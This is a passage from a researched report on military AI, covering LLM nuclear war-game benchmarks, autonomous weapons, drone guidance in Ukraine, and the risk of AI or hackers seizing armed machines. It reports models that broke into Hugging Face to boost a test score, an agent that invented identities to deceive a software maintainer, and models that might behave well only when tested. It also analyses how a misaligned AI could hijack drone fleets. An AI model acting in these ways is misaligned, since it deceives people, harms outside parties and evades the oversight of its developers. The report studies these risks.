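*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. It used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put every question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them 8–22% of the time. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

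The difference between 2% and 95% is partly one of counting, because Jensen and colleagues counted answers while Payne counted games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the difference may come from the rules, the choice of models, or the way a crisis builds up over many turns.

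Newer models' decisions can also depend on details such as the nationality of enemy civilians. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

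### From war games to real commands

We can't estimate from these experiments how likely a real army is to start a nuclear war. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said people will remain in control of these decisions. In a headquarters, a model would have its own instructions and access to intelligence, and officers could ignore its advice. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher whom Jacobs quotes, says major powers already use AI in war games but that it is unclear how much they use it in real decisions. There has also been no nuclear war between great powers to check the simulations against.

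The experiments are better evidence about whether commanders should trust the advice. If an officer can get a different recommendation by asking again, the first one is a poor basis for a nuclear threat. Zhao expects planners to rely on AI more when they have very little time, and GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games also changed most under time pressure. Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so he could not fully isolate the effect of time.

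### The false alarm of 1983

One night in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch near Moscow, had very little time to decide what to tell his superiors. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The radar operators he called saw nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight glinting off clouds for missile launches.

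Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. It would not have considered whether to trust a new satellite, or understood how many people might die. Rodriguez objected that today's language models have a lot of information about nuclear strategy and might reason much as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that they might, but asked how reliably. Nobody has real data on surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a model on, and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data.

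He does see a use for AI in such a crisis. Developers could train a system to argue that an alarm is false and remind officers to check for a training tape or a research rocket. This would help Petrov's successors without giving the machine any say over a launch. It would also help an officer who was less sceptical than Petrov, since one man's good judgement is little evidence of what others would have done.

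### Machines that choose human targets

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) argues that people are morally and legally responsible for decisions to use force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. To bear it properly, they need to intend the consequences of an attack, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly when, where or why it will strike.

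The ICRC adds that letting machines make life-and-death decisions diminishes the moral agency of the user and the dignity of the person under attack. Enemy soldiers have this dignity too, so a weapon that picked out people to kill would be objectionable even if it never hit a civilian. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans the use of autonomous weapons against people, though the dignity objection doesn't apply to weapons such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The treaty would also ban any autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

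One could object that artillery crews also kill people they have never seen. The usual answer is that the crew chose a particular place and moment to attack. This clearly distinguishes artillery from a munition that searches a district for an hour, but the difference is much smaller for a munition that searches a single field for two minutes.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The disputed reports from Gaza and Iran are mainly about decision-support systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention concern about human oversight of Lavender, an Israeli system for distinguishing militants from civilians in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 from interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some of them said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database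 that helps analysts compare intelligence.

In both accounts, software supplied information about people the army might attack. The accounts differ on how much the software decided and how carefully officers checked its output. Without the army's records, outsiders can't work out how many deaths the software's errors caused.

Claims about Iran need the same caution. Proof that a force used AI in planning would not show that the AI proposed a particular target or was to blame for civilian deaths. The intelligence might have been out of date, or an officer might have misread it. Investigators would need to see what the software recommended, what data it used and what the officers checked.

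These cases matter even though they do not prove that a weapon chose its own human targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" can come to mean a person who presses a button with little idea of what the system is doing or why. That person would catch few of the hundred false targets in the busy district.

### People make mistakes too

Human beings kill civilians by mistake and start wars without AI. Scharre accepts this and adds that people also commit atrocities on purpose. In August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul after people misidentified the target. Common Dreams (2021) replies that a single targeting algorithm used across a continent could cause far larger errors. However, once developers understand a mistake in shared software, they can correct it in every machine with one update, while an army has to retrain its soldiers in groups.

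It is harder to say whether people are safer than AI in a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom Payne cites, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. Those models are old, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts their questions. Payne also points out that luck may partly explain why great powers have gone 80 years without a nuclear war, in which case people are less restrained than they seem.

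Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to be more precise than soldiers. If the supporters are right, there may be fewer ordinary mistakes, but a shared fault could still cause a very large mistake. Suppose the fault in the 1,000 drones appeared on only one day in 200. The drones would make half as many wrong attacks on average as the gunners, and an army that looked only at averages would prefer them. But it would still need a way to stop all 1,000 on the day the fault appeared.

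## The case for building autonomous weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons think an army without them would lose the war, or at least lose more people. Many Ukrainian commanders and manufacturers hold this view, as do some American defence officials and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Supporters can hold it and still accept that a shared fault might one day send a thousand drones after the wrong targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes that robots will commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. Kyle Bogosian, who has served in an artillery unit, wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum against campaigning for a ban.

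They have four main arguments, about survival, deterrence, soldiers' lives and restraint. Each depends on different evidence, so one may hold where another fails.

### Survival against a larger army

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington research organisation CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It says the Ukrainian armed forces' central aim is to replace people in direct combat with machines, and calls this an "existential necessity".

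Remote control has limits because every piloted drone needs a trained pilot and a working radio link. Software that flies the last stretch reduces the need for both. Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less, according to CSIS, while the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that without such software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

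Ukraine also needs speed to defend its cities against large groups of Shahed attack drones. hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* describes an interceptor that automates 95% of the interception process. An operator watches the incoming drones, picks one and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest. The defence ministry says in *Next-generation interceptors* that such autonomy allows a faster response to mass attacks.

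Even some sceptics expect countries in Ukraine's position to use whatever weapons they have. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. But he also says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) that a state facing an existential threat will use any means possible. He is predicting what such states will do, not justifying it, and the prediction would apply equally to a government that only imagined the threat. The survival argument is strong for a country under invasion but much weaker for one at peace.

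### What automatic guidance adds

The best evidence that AI makes drones more effective concerns terminal guidance, software that flies a drone the rest of the way to its target after a pilot has locked on. CSIS reports that this raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures are estimates that several interviewees from the armed forces and industry agreed on, and some of those interviewees make the equipment.

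Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that, by his own count, 43% of the team's manually flown sorties hit their target. In 2026 the Ukrainian government tested guidance systems from seven manufacturers (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

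| Drones | Result | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, typical | 10–20% hit | CSIS | Interviewees' estimates |
| Manual, one team | 43% of sorties hit, or 20–30% including missions called off before launch | Jajcay | His own count |
| Automatic guidance, in combat | 70–80% hit | CSIS | Interviewees' estimates |
| Automatic guidance, in a trial | Six of seven manufacturers hit at least twice in three tries | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Up to 21 test flights |

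Jajcay's count makes the higher figure plausible. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of his team's sorties. If guidance had saved all of those drones and they had all hit, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. In practice it would have saved fewer, because the pilot has to find the target before the software can lock on. Even a rise to 74% would be less than a twofold improvement, whereas the midpoints of CSIS's ranges imply a fivefold one. Guidance probably helps most where pilots are inexperienced and jamming is heavy.

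The trial is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that hits its target half the time has a 50% chance of passing a test that requires two hits in three tries. Hitting a target is also easier on a test range than on a front line.

All these drones were semi-autonomous weapons. The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone with a longer range, may be more autonomous. Nick Brown, of the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). But Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described a more limited role for AI to Business Insider. He said the Hornet communicates with its operator by satellite and holds its lock on a target if a steep dive breaks the connection.

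The strikes appear to have helped Ukraine, regardless of who picks the targets. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay, and that longer-range drones using it began relentlessly hitting Russian supply convoys in spring 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes much of Ukraine's success that spring to precise strikes in large numbers. The army's planning and intelligence also improved those strikes, so the software was only partly responsible for their success.

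### Deterrence

Luckey wants the United States to arm its allies until they are "prickly porcupines" that nobody wants to step on, according to Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots*. A small country that can't match a large neighbour's army may still be able to afford enough cheap drones to make an invasion fail. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* adds that autonomous weapons make a government's threats more credible, because it can carry them out precisely and cheaply without mobilising a large force.

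The argument is harder to make if both sides automate, because the invader then has cheap drones too and risks fewer of its own soldiers. Deterrence would still work only if automation helped defenders more than attackers. Russia is already working on automating its drones, as Bondar (2026) describes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

On land, drones may help deter an invasion. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, describes a zone within 15–20 kilometres of the Ukrainian front where drones endanger anyone who enters. Attackers have to cross this zone in the open, while defenders can often stay under cover. Russia has kept attacking in spite of the drones, which shows that a determined government may accept the losses. But Ukraine had few drones when Russia invaded in 2022, so the continued attacks don't show that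 drones can't deter an invasion.

Robots may also be worse than soldiers at showing that a country is willing to fight. American troops stationed in an allied country deter an attack partly because the attacker would have to kill Americans. Luckey wants the United States to stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store", but an enemy could blow up a warehouse of American-made drones without killing any Americans. Software is also harder to show off than ships, which a rival can count in a satellite photograph. A rival can't see how good a classifier is, and might attack because it underestimated one.

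The Belfer Center also warns of unintended escalation, but Bogosian thinks clashes between machines would be easier to settle, because a government can accept money for a lost robot but not for a dead soldier.

### Fewer dead soldiers

In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry. The Russians surrendered, and no Ukrainians were killed or wounded. He said ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

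The Decoder cautions that unmanned weapons are not necessarily autonomous. People steered the robots in the 2024 assault near Kharkiv, and much of the benefit to soldiers comes from remote control. Autonomy could still save the lives of some drone operators. Jajcay says operators are often up to ten kilometres from their drones, which can put them well inside the zone that enemy drones patrol, although the Australian Army Research Centre writes that drones strike "at no risk to the operator". A drone that needs no radio link would let operators work from much further back.

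Enemy drones also kill the soldiers that an army's own drones protect. Small piloted attack drones caused 70% of injuries to Ukrainian troops and civilians near Pokrovsk, according to a medical facility's figures cited by the Institute for the Study of War. An army therefore saves lives by having better drones than its enemy, and may save none if both sides' drones improve equally. Supporters can answer that Ukraine cannot make Russia give up its drones, so giving up its own would only leave Ukrainian soldiers more exposed.

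The saving could also disappear if governments went to war more often. Suppose that S soldiers and C civilians die in an average war, and that robots replace all the soldiers without changing the number of civilian deaths. Total deaths then rise only if the number of wars grows by a factor of more than

(S + C) ÷ C

Governments would have to fight more than twice as many wars if half the dead are civilians, but only just over a third more if three quarters are.

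Bogosian assumed the first ratio and modelled how governments weigh the costs of war. He found that robots would increase total deaths only if governments counted the extra cost of losing soldiers instead of comparable machines as more than a third of a war's total cost. He thought deaths could rise or fall, with better results in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions. He added that remotely controlled vehicles would have the same effect, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not prevent it. He disclosed that, when he wrote the post, he had just started work on a research proposal for the US Army.

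### Machines without fear or revenge

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that robots could show more restraint than soldiers in his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, but a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is identified. It also wouldn't act out of panic or revenge, and it could record what happens and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half said they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect.

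Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack a robot decides to make against coded rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the weapon from firing if the attack would break them. He expects robots to behave better than people in certain narrow settings, though not perfectly. He has supported a moratorium on deploying them until they can meet that standard, which makes him a more cautious supporter of autonomous weapons than Luckey.

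The Belfer Center describes existing warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians passing through an area or the symbols on humanitarian sites.

The war in Ukraine shows that precise weapons do little to protect civilians if the attacker wants to harm them. The pilot of a small attack drone watches the target until impact. Even so, the Institute for the Study of War collected statements by Ukrainian officials about 117 Russian strikes on civilian targets by such drones between August and December 2025. The targets included cyclists, buses and ambulances. The institute argues that the strikes are deliberate and that one purpose is to empty towns near the front.

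A robot with Arkin's governor would have refused these attacks, but the commanders who want them would also choose its rules. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit that CSIS describes, can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. A drone needs that ability both to spare civilian cars and to hunt them. Recording attacks may not help either, since Russian military bloggers already publish videos of attacks on civilians and boast about them.

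Supporters reply that this is a problem with the Russian army rather than with drones. Both armies have drones in similar numbers, but the UN found that 95% of the civilian harm from drone strikes in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory. That is a good reply to people who blame the technology, but it also means that Arkin's robots would restrain only armies that want restraint. In those armies, the robots could still prevent killings by individual soldiers who were frightened, angry or cruel.

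### More precise strikes, or just more strikes?

Precision reduces the harm per target but may increase total harm if an army attacks more targets. Suppose each hit has a 2% chance of killing a civilian, each miss has a 1% chance, and automatic guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%. These chances are invented.

| Case | Drones launched | Hits | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1,000 | 150 | 11.5 |
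| Guided, same number of hits | 200 | 150 | 3.5 |
| Guided, same number of drones | 1,000 | 750 | 17.5 |

An army that runs out of targets would kill fewer civilians after adopting the software, while one that had been short of drones might kill more. In Ukraine the number of strikes has grown. The defence ministry said in 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, though some of these probably replaced manual ones. Jajcay found that most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and he presumed that commanders used the drones because they had them.

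Ukrainian commanders could fairly object that they want to hit five times as many Russian military targets, and that doing so might end the war sooner. They could also say that the alternative is often artillery, which may do more damage around the target. Both arguments depend on the targets really being military.

### The argument about AI risk

Luckey says he is "a lot more worried about evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about AI deciding to wipe everyone out. Many supporters agree, and think people who fear an AI takeover misunderstand what the weapons contain.

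The small models that Ukrainian companies build to guide drones are too simple to seek power. The companies train them on small sets of images so that they can run on cheap chips. One firm, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module with its own camera for $50–100. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software does not understand the situation as an operator does. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that the drones could perform tasks they had been trained for but could not adapt without people.

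Supporters also think refusing to build the weapons is riskier than building them, because other countries will build them anyway. Bradley Boyd, who once directed the development of AI for combat at the Pentagon, writes in an essay that the potential is so promising that "no military will forgo developing these systems" (in Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*). Bogosian adds that arms control seems to work only for weapons not vital to national security. If they are right, a careful country that abstained would leave the technology to less careful ones and might lose a war to them.

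This argument is persuasive if the danger is an aggressive government, but less so if the danger is AI that turns on its own side, because a country can't protect itself from that by adding another automated army. A careful country's robots could still help it defeat someone else's rogue ones, but only if the country stayed careful while racing to keep up. Richard Stevens also objects in Mind Matters that selling autonomous weapons around the world would arm the evil people Luckey fears.

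Finally, Bogosian expects machines that kill people to face stricter safety and reliability requirements than any others, and thinks civilian developers could use the resulting tests and standards to control their own AI. Armies have decades of experience with ship defence guns and Patriot missile batteries, but Boyd points out that these contain no AI in the modern sense. Engineers can learn how to limit a weapon's area and targets from systems that use fixed rules and radar, but they learn much less about controlling a general model that might behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested.

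### Narrow drones under a general model

The weapons may stay simple while the software that directs them becomes more complex. Boyd describes a possible next step in which commanders tell an AI agent to establish air superiority, and the agent directs many systems to do so. This would remove the people who slow down today's networks. Anduril's Lattice software can already assign tasks to drones and ground vehicles without human intervention, according to Mind Matters.

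A drone's simplicity offers little protection in such a network. Some guidance modules lock on to whatever point the pilot selects on the screen, and they would do the same if a general model could select the point. The argument that the systems are narrow therefore holds only as long as people select the targets. Ukraine's armed forces intend to keep people in charge of decisions to attack, but CSIS reports that they want to automate everything else wherever it helps.

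Boyd argues that armies that want to win have their own reasons to be cautious and keep people involved, because AI becomes less reliable as conditions depart from its training data, which often happens in war. Luckey says that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. Bogosian argues instead that a machine able to reason as well as a soldier would be just as suspicious of strange or unlawful orders.

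Bogosian's answer can't be combined with the claim that the weapons are too simple to be dangerous. A $50 module has no aims of its own, but it also can't tell that an order is illegal. A robot that could judge orders would need something much closer to a general model, and its developers would then have to make sure its aims were sound. Armies could avoid the choice by keeping the drones simple and restricting them to areas and types of target that people had approved before launch, but they would lose some of the speed that many of them wanted from automation.

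## Could an AI or a hacker seize the machines?

An AI that no army had put in command might still take control of military robots by hacking them, even if the robots ran only narrow programs. A hostile state or a criminal might do the same. If armed robots are hard to hack, they are of little use to a misaligned AI unless someone gives it control of them.

Researchers have taken control of single robots and shown that some attacks could spread from one robot to another. There is no public record of anyone seizing a whole fleet of armed machines. The main reason to worry is that armies are connecting more machines to the same software while AI models are getting much better at breaking into networks.

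### Where control can be lost

Pilots control many drones by radio. Jamming the link only cuts off the pilot, but an attacker who can impersonate the pilot can steer the drone. Either way, the attacker usually has to be within radio range and can reach only one machine or a small group at a time. A drone that accepts no signals after launch is safe from this kind of attack, but its owners can't recall it.

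An intruder could do much more with access to command-and-control software. The software already has valid connections to many weapons and translates orders into a form each one accepts, so the intruder might not need to know how any particular drone works.

An attacker could also corrupt the software before it reaches the army, by breaking into a manufacturer, a parts supplier or the server that distributes updates. The harmful code could then sit unnoticed on thousands of machines for months. Drones without radios are also vulnerable, because somebody has to install their software before launch.

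Finally, an attacker might bribe, threaten or deceive operators, technicians and programmers who have legitimate access. The secret loyalties described above are an extreme case, in which the software's developer is the attacker.

Disabling machines is usually easier than controlling them. An enemy state might be satisfied with switching off a fleet on the first day of a war, but that would not help an AI that needed a force of its own.

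### The American drone that Iran captured in 2011

On 4 December 2011 Iranian media reported that Iran had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone used for surveillance. State television showed it four days later, apparently almost intact. The NATO force in Afghanistan said the aircraft might be one that had been flying over western Afghanistan when its operators lost control of it.

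The two governments have never agreed on what happened. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the drone and landed it. American officials blamed a malfunction and said they had no sign of hostile action. The drone's good condition is some evidence for Iran's account, but a malfunctioning drone could also have come down fairly gently. Neither government has published records that would settle the question.

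President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused. Iran later displayed what it called copies, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers said was modelled on the RQ-170. So Iran gained a design to study, whichever account is true. But even by its own account, Iran captured one unarmed aircraft.

### Flaws in commercial and military robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models, two four-legged and two humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw let an attacker within short wireless range take complete control of a robot. The researchers said an infected robot could also find and infect others nearby without human help.

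They had told Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that the company also said its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it. That default reasonably addresses fears of a worldwide takeover over the internet, but it doesn't protect against an attacker standing nearby. Makris was particularly worried that a police force in Nottinghamshire, England, was testing one of the four-legged models.

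*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a study of Unitree's G1, found that the robot had two layers of encryption but also critical flaws. A year later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, again gained full control of a G1. He too thought the attack could spread between robots, but he had tried this with only two of them in one room, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Unitree responded faster this time and released new software on 1 September 2026.

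These are civilian machines, but armed forces use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics. Spanish researchers found three serious flaws in its control app. An intruder on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could watch through its cameras, steer it, trigger its emergency stop or lock out the real operator. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, says nobody has reported a fix.

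A new public database suggests that weak security is common in robots. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could use about two thirds over a network without logging in or waiting for a user to do anything, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The compilers could confirm a fix for only half, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. But the database includes only publicly disclosed flaws, and armies keep many of theirs secret, so we can learn little from it about how secure military robots are on average.

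### The US Army's prototype command network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the system was "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access unnoticed.

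BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a system that let any authorised user open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance. The system kept no log of what users did. Outside companies had supplied applications that the Army had not checked. One of these had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed.

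Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform. Palmer Luckey said Anduril had simply turned on security features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype did not use. He accused the leakers of knowing this, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the report had helped the Army find and reduce the vulnerabilities.

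The memo is good evidence that the Army gave soldiers an insecure prototype. It does not report a break-in, and such reviews are meant to find faults early. However, the contractor had boasted that it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the award, and a company working at that speed may easily leave security until later.

The Army has since expanded the project. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (July 2026) says that NGC2 will replace separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with one shared body of data, and that a corps headquarters will receive it later in the year. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counts more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, all built around Lattice. Some of these applications help soldiers operate drones.

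Officials told Axios that they now scan every application before it enters the network and keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent exercise, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. The Army has not published an independent test of the whole network, so outsiders can't tell whether it has solved the problems in the 2025 memo.

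### AI models that break into networks

The people who found these flaws were human experts. By late 2026, AI models could do some of the same work alone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had broken in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

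AISI told the models only that their task was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems, and it had not planted a route for them to find. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

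- AISI had turned off the models' own safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines, although they had no login details.

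The last condition matters most for an AI trying to get in from outside, and less when an insider or a captured tablet has already given the attacker some access.

Tests on real products show a similar improvement, but with clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category.

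Models have also broken into real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking problems, with both made less likely to refuse such work. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the models got online and broke into Hugging Face to get data that would improve their score. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before learning where it had come from.

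Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to people calling the models "rogue". She argued that OpenAI had given them a hacking task and the tools for it, and that a badly designed reward explained the rest of their behaviour. She is right that the incident is poor evidence that models seek power, but it is evidence of what they can do, because Hugging Face was a real organisation outside the test and had not agreed to take part.

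Public Digital (2026) describes another incident, in which an AI agent with open internet access invented online identities during an AISI test and used them to try to get a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI had disabled the model's safety filters for this test too. Maintainers decide what goes into programs that other people install, so a similar deception could be a way into a military supplier.

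Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to such incidents by calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He said detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

### How military networks differ from the test

Zero Energy imitates a small company whose computers all run in its own building. It has no real users, cloud services or old equipment. A military command network may have all of these, along with radios, vehicles and weapons that run specialised software. Armies also employ people to watch for intruders, and they keep some networks separate from the internet, so an attacker would first need a way in.

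To command a drone, an intruder with an administrator's account would still have to find out which program sends orders, what form the orders take and whether somebody has to approve them. An AI could learn some of this by studying captured machines, which are plentiful in Ukraine, but it would have few chances to practise on a working headquarters without setting off an alarm.

Evidence about whether AI can break into networks that control machinery is limited. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke into AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had managed it. AISI noted when it first tested Mythos in April 2026 that its simulations were easier targets than real networks.

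Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concluded from Zero Energy that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He said Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He noted that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

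The same may be true of some military ones. The prototype in the 2025 memo did not log what its users did, so its defenders would have had trouble noticing an intruder. A mature, closely watched network would be a much harder target than Zero Energy, but a hurried prototype could be an easier one.

Attackers may soon have such models without any safeguards. Haigh expects that during 2027, models that anyone can download and modify will match Astra's hacking ability.

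### Obstacles to seizing a whole fleet

Even a very good hacker would find it hard to take thousands of armed machines at once, partly because they don't all belong to one network. A break-in at an American headquarters gives no access to Chinese drones, and the American military services each expect to keep control of their own machines.

Hardware also varies between manufacturers, so a command that steers one company's quadcopter may not work on another's, and a flaw in one may not exist in the other. The guidance systems in Ukraine's 2026 trial came from seven manufacturers. This variety protected armies because attackers needed months of expert work for each type of drone. It will protect them less if an AI can do that work overnight for a few hundred dollars.

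Encryption stops outsiders from reading or imitating orders as long as the keys stay secret, and signed commands let a machine check who sent them. Neither helps much if the intruder controls the computer that holds the keys.

If Laflamme is right, an infected robot could infect another one nearby. In a warehouse with hundreds of robots side by side, the infection might spread to all of them. Short range slows an attack that spreads directly between machines, so robots several kilometres apart along a front would be much safer.

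Small drones also run out of power quickly. A quadcopter that flies for 25 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres, and then somebody has to change its battery. Crews normally attach the explosives shortly before launch, so most drones in storage are unarmed. A hijacker would therefore get one attack from the drones that were ready, unless the crews kept preparing more, unaware that anything was wrong. One attack could still be terrible if several thousand drones were ready near a city.

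These obstacles make a lasting takeover by hacking alone unlikely at present. They offer less protection against a sudden raid, or against an attacker who only wants to disable the fleet.

### When many machines share one part

Common-mode failure could defeat several of these protections together. Suppose an army has five fleets, each with its own command system, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each. If the five chances are independent, the chance of losing all five is

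0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

If five fleets have separate control systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being seized, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. If one shared system with the same 10% chance commands all five fleets, the chance of losing them all is 1 in 10, which is 10,000 times as high.

Separate systems do raise the chance of losing at least one fleet. With five systems, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single system. An army that could not tolerate even one captured fleet might reasonably prefer a single system guarded by all its security staff. But to make a total loss as unlikely as it is with five systems, the staff would have to cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 0.001%.

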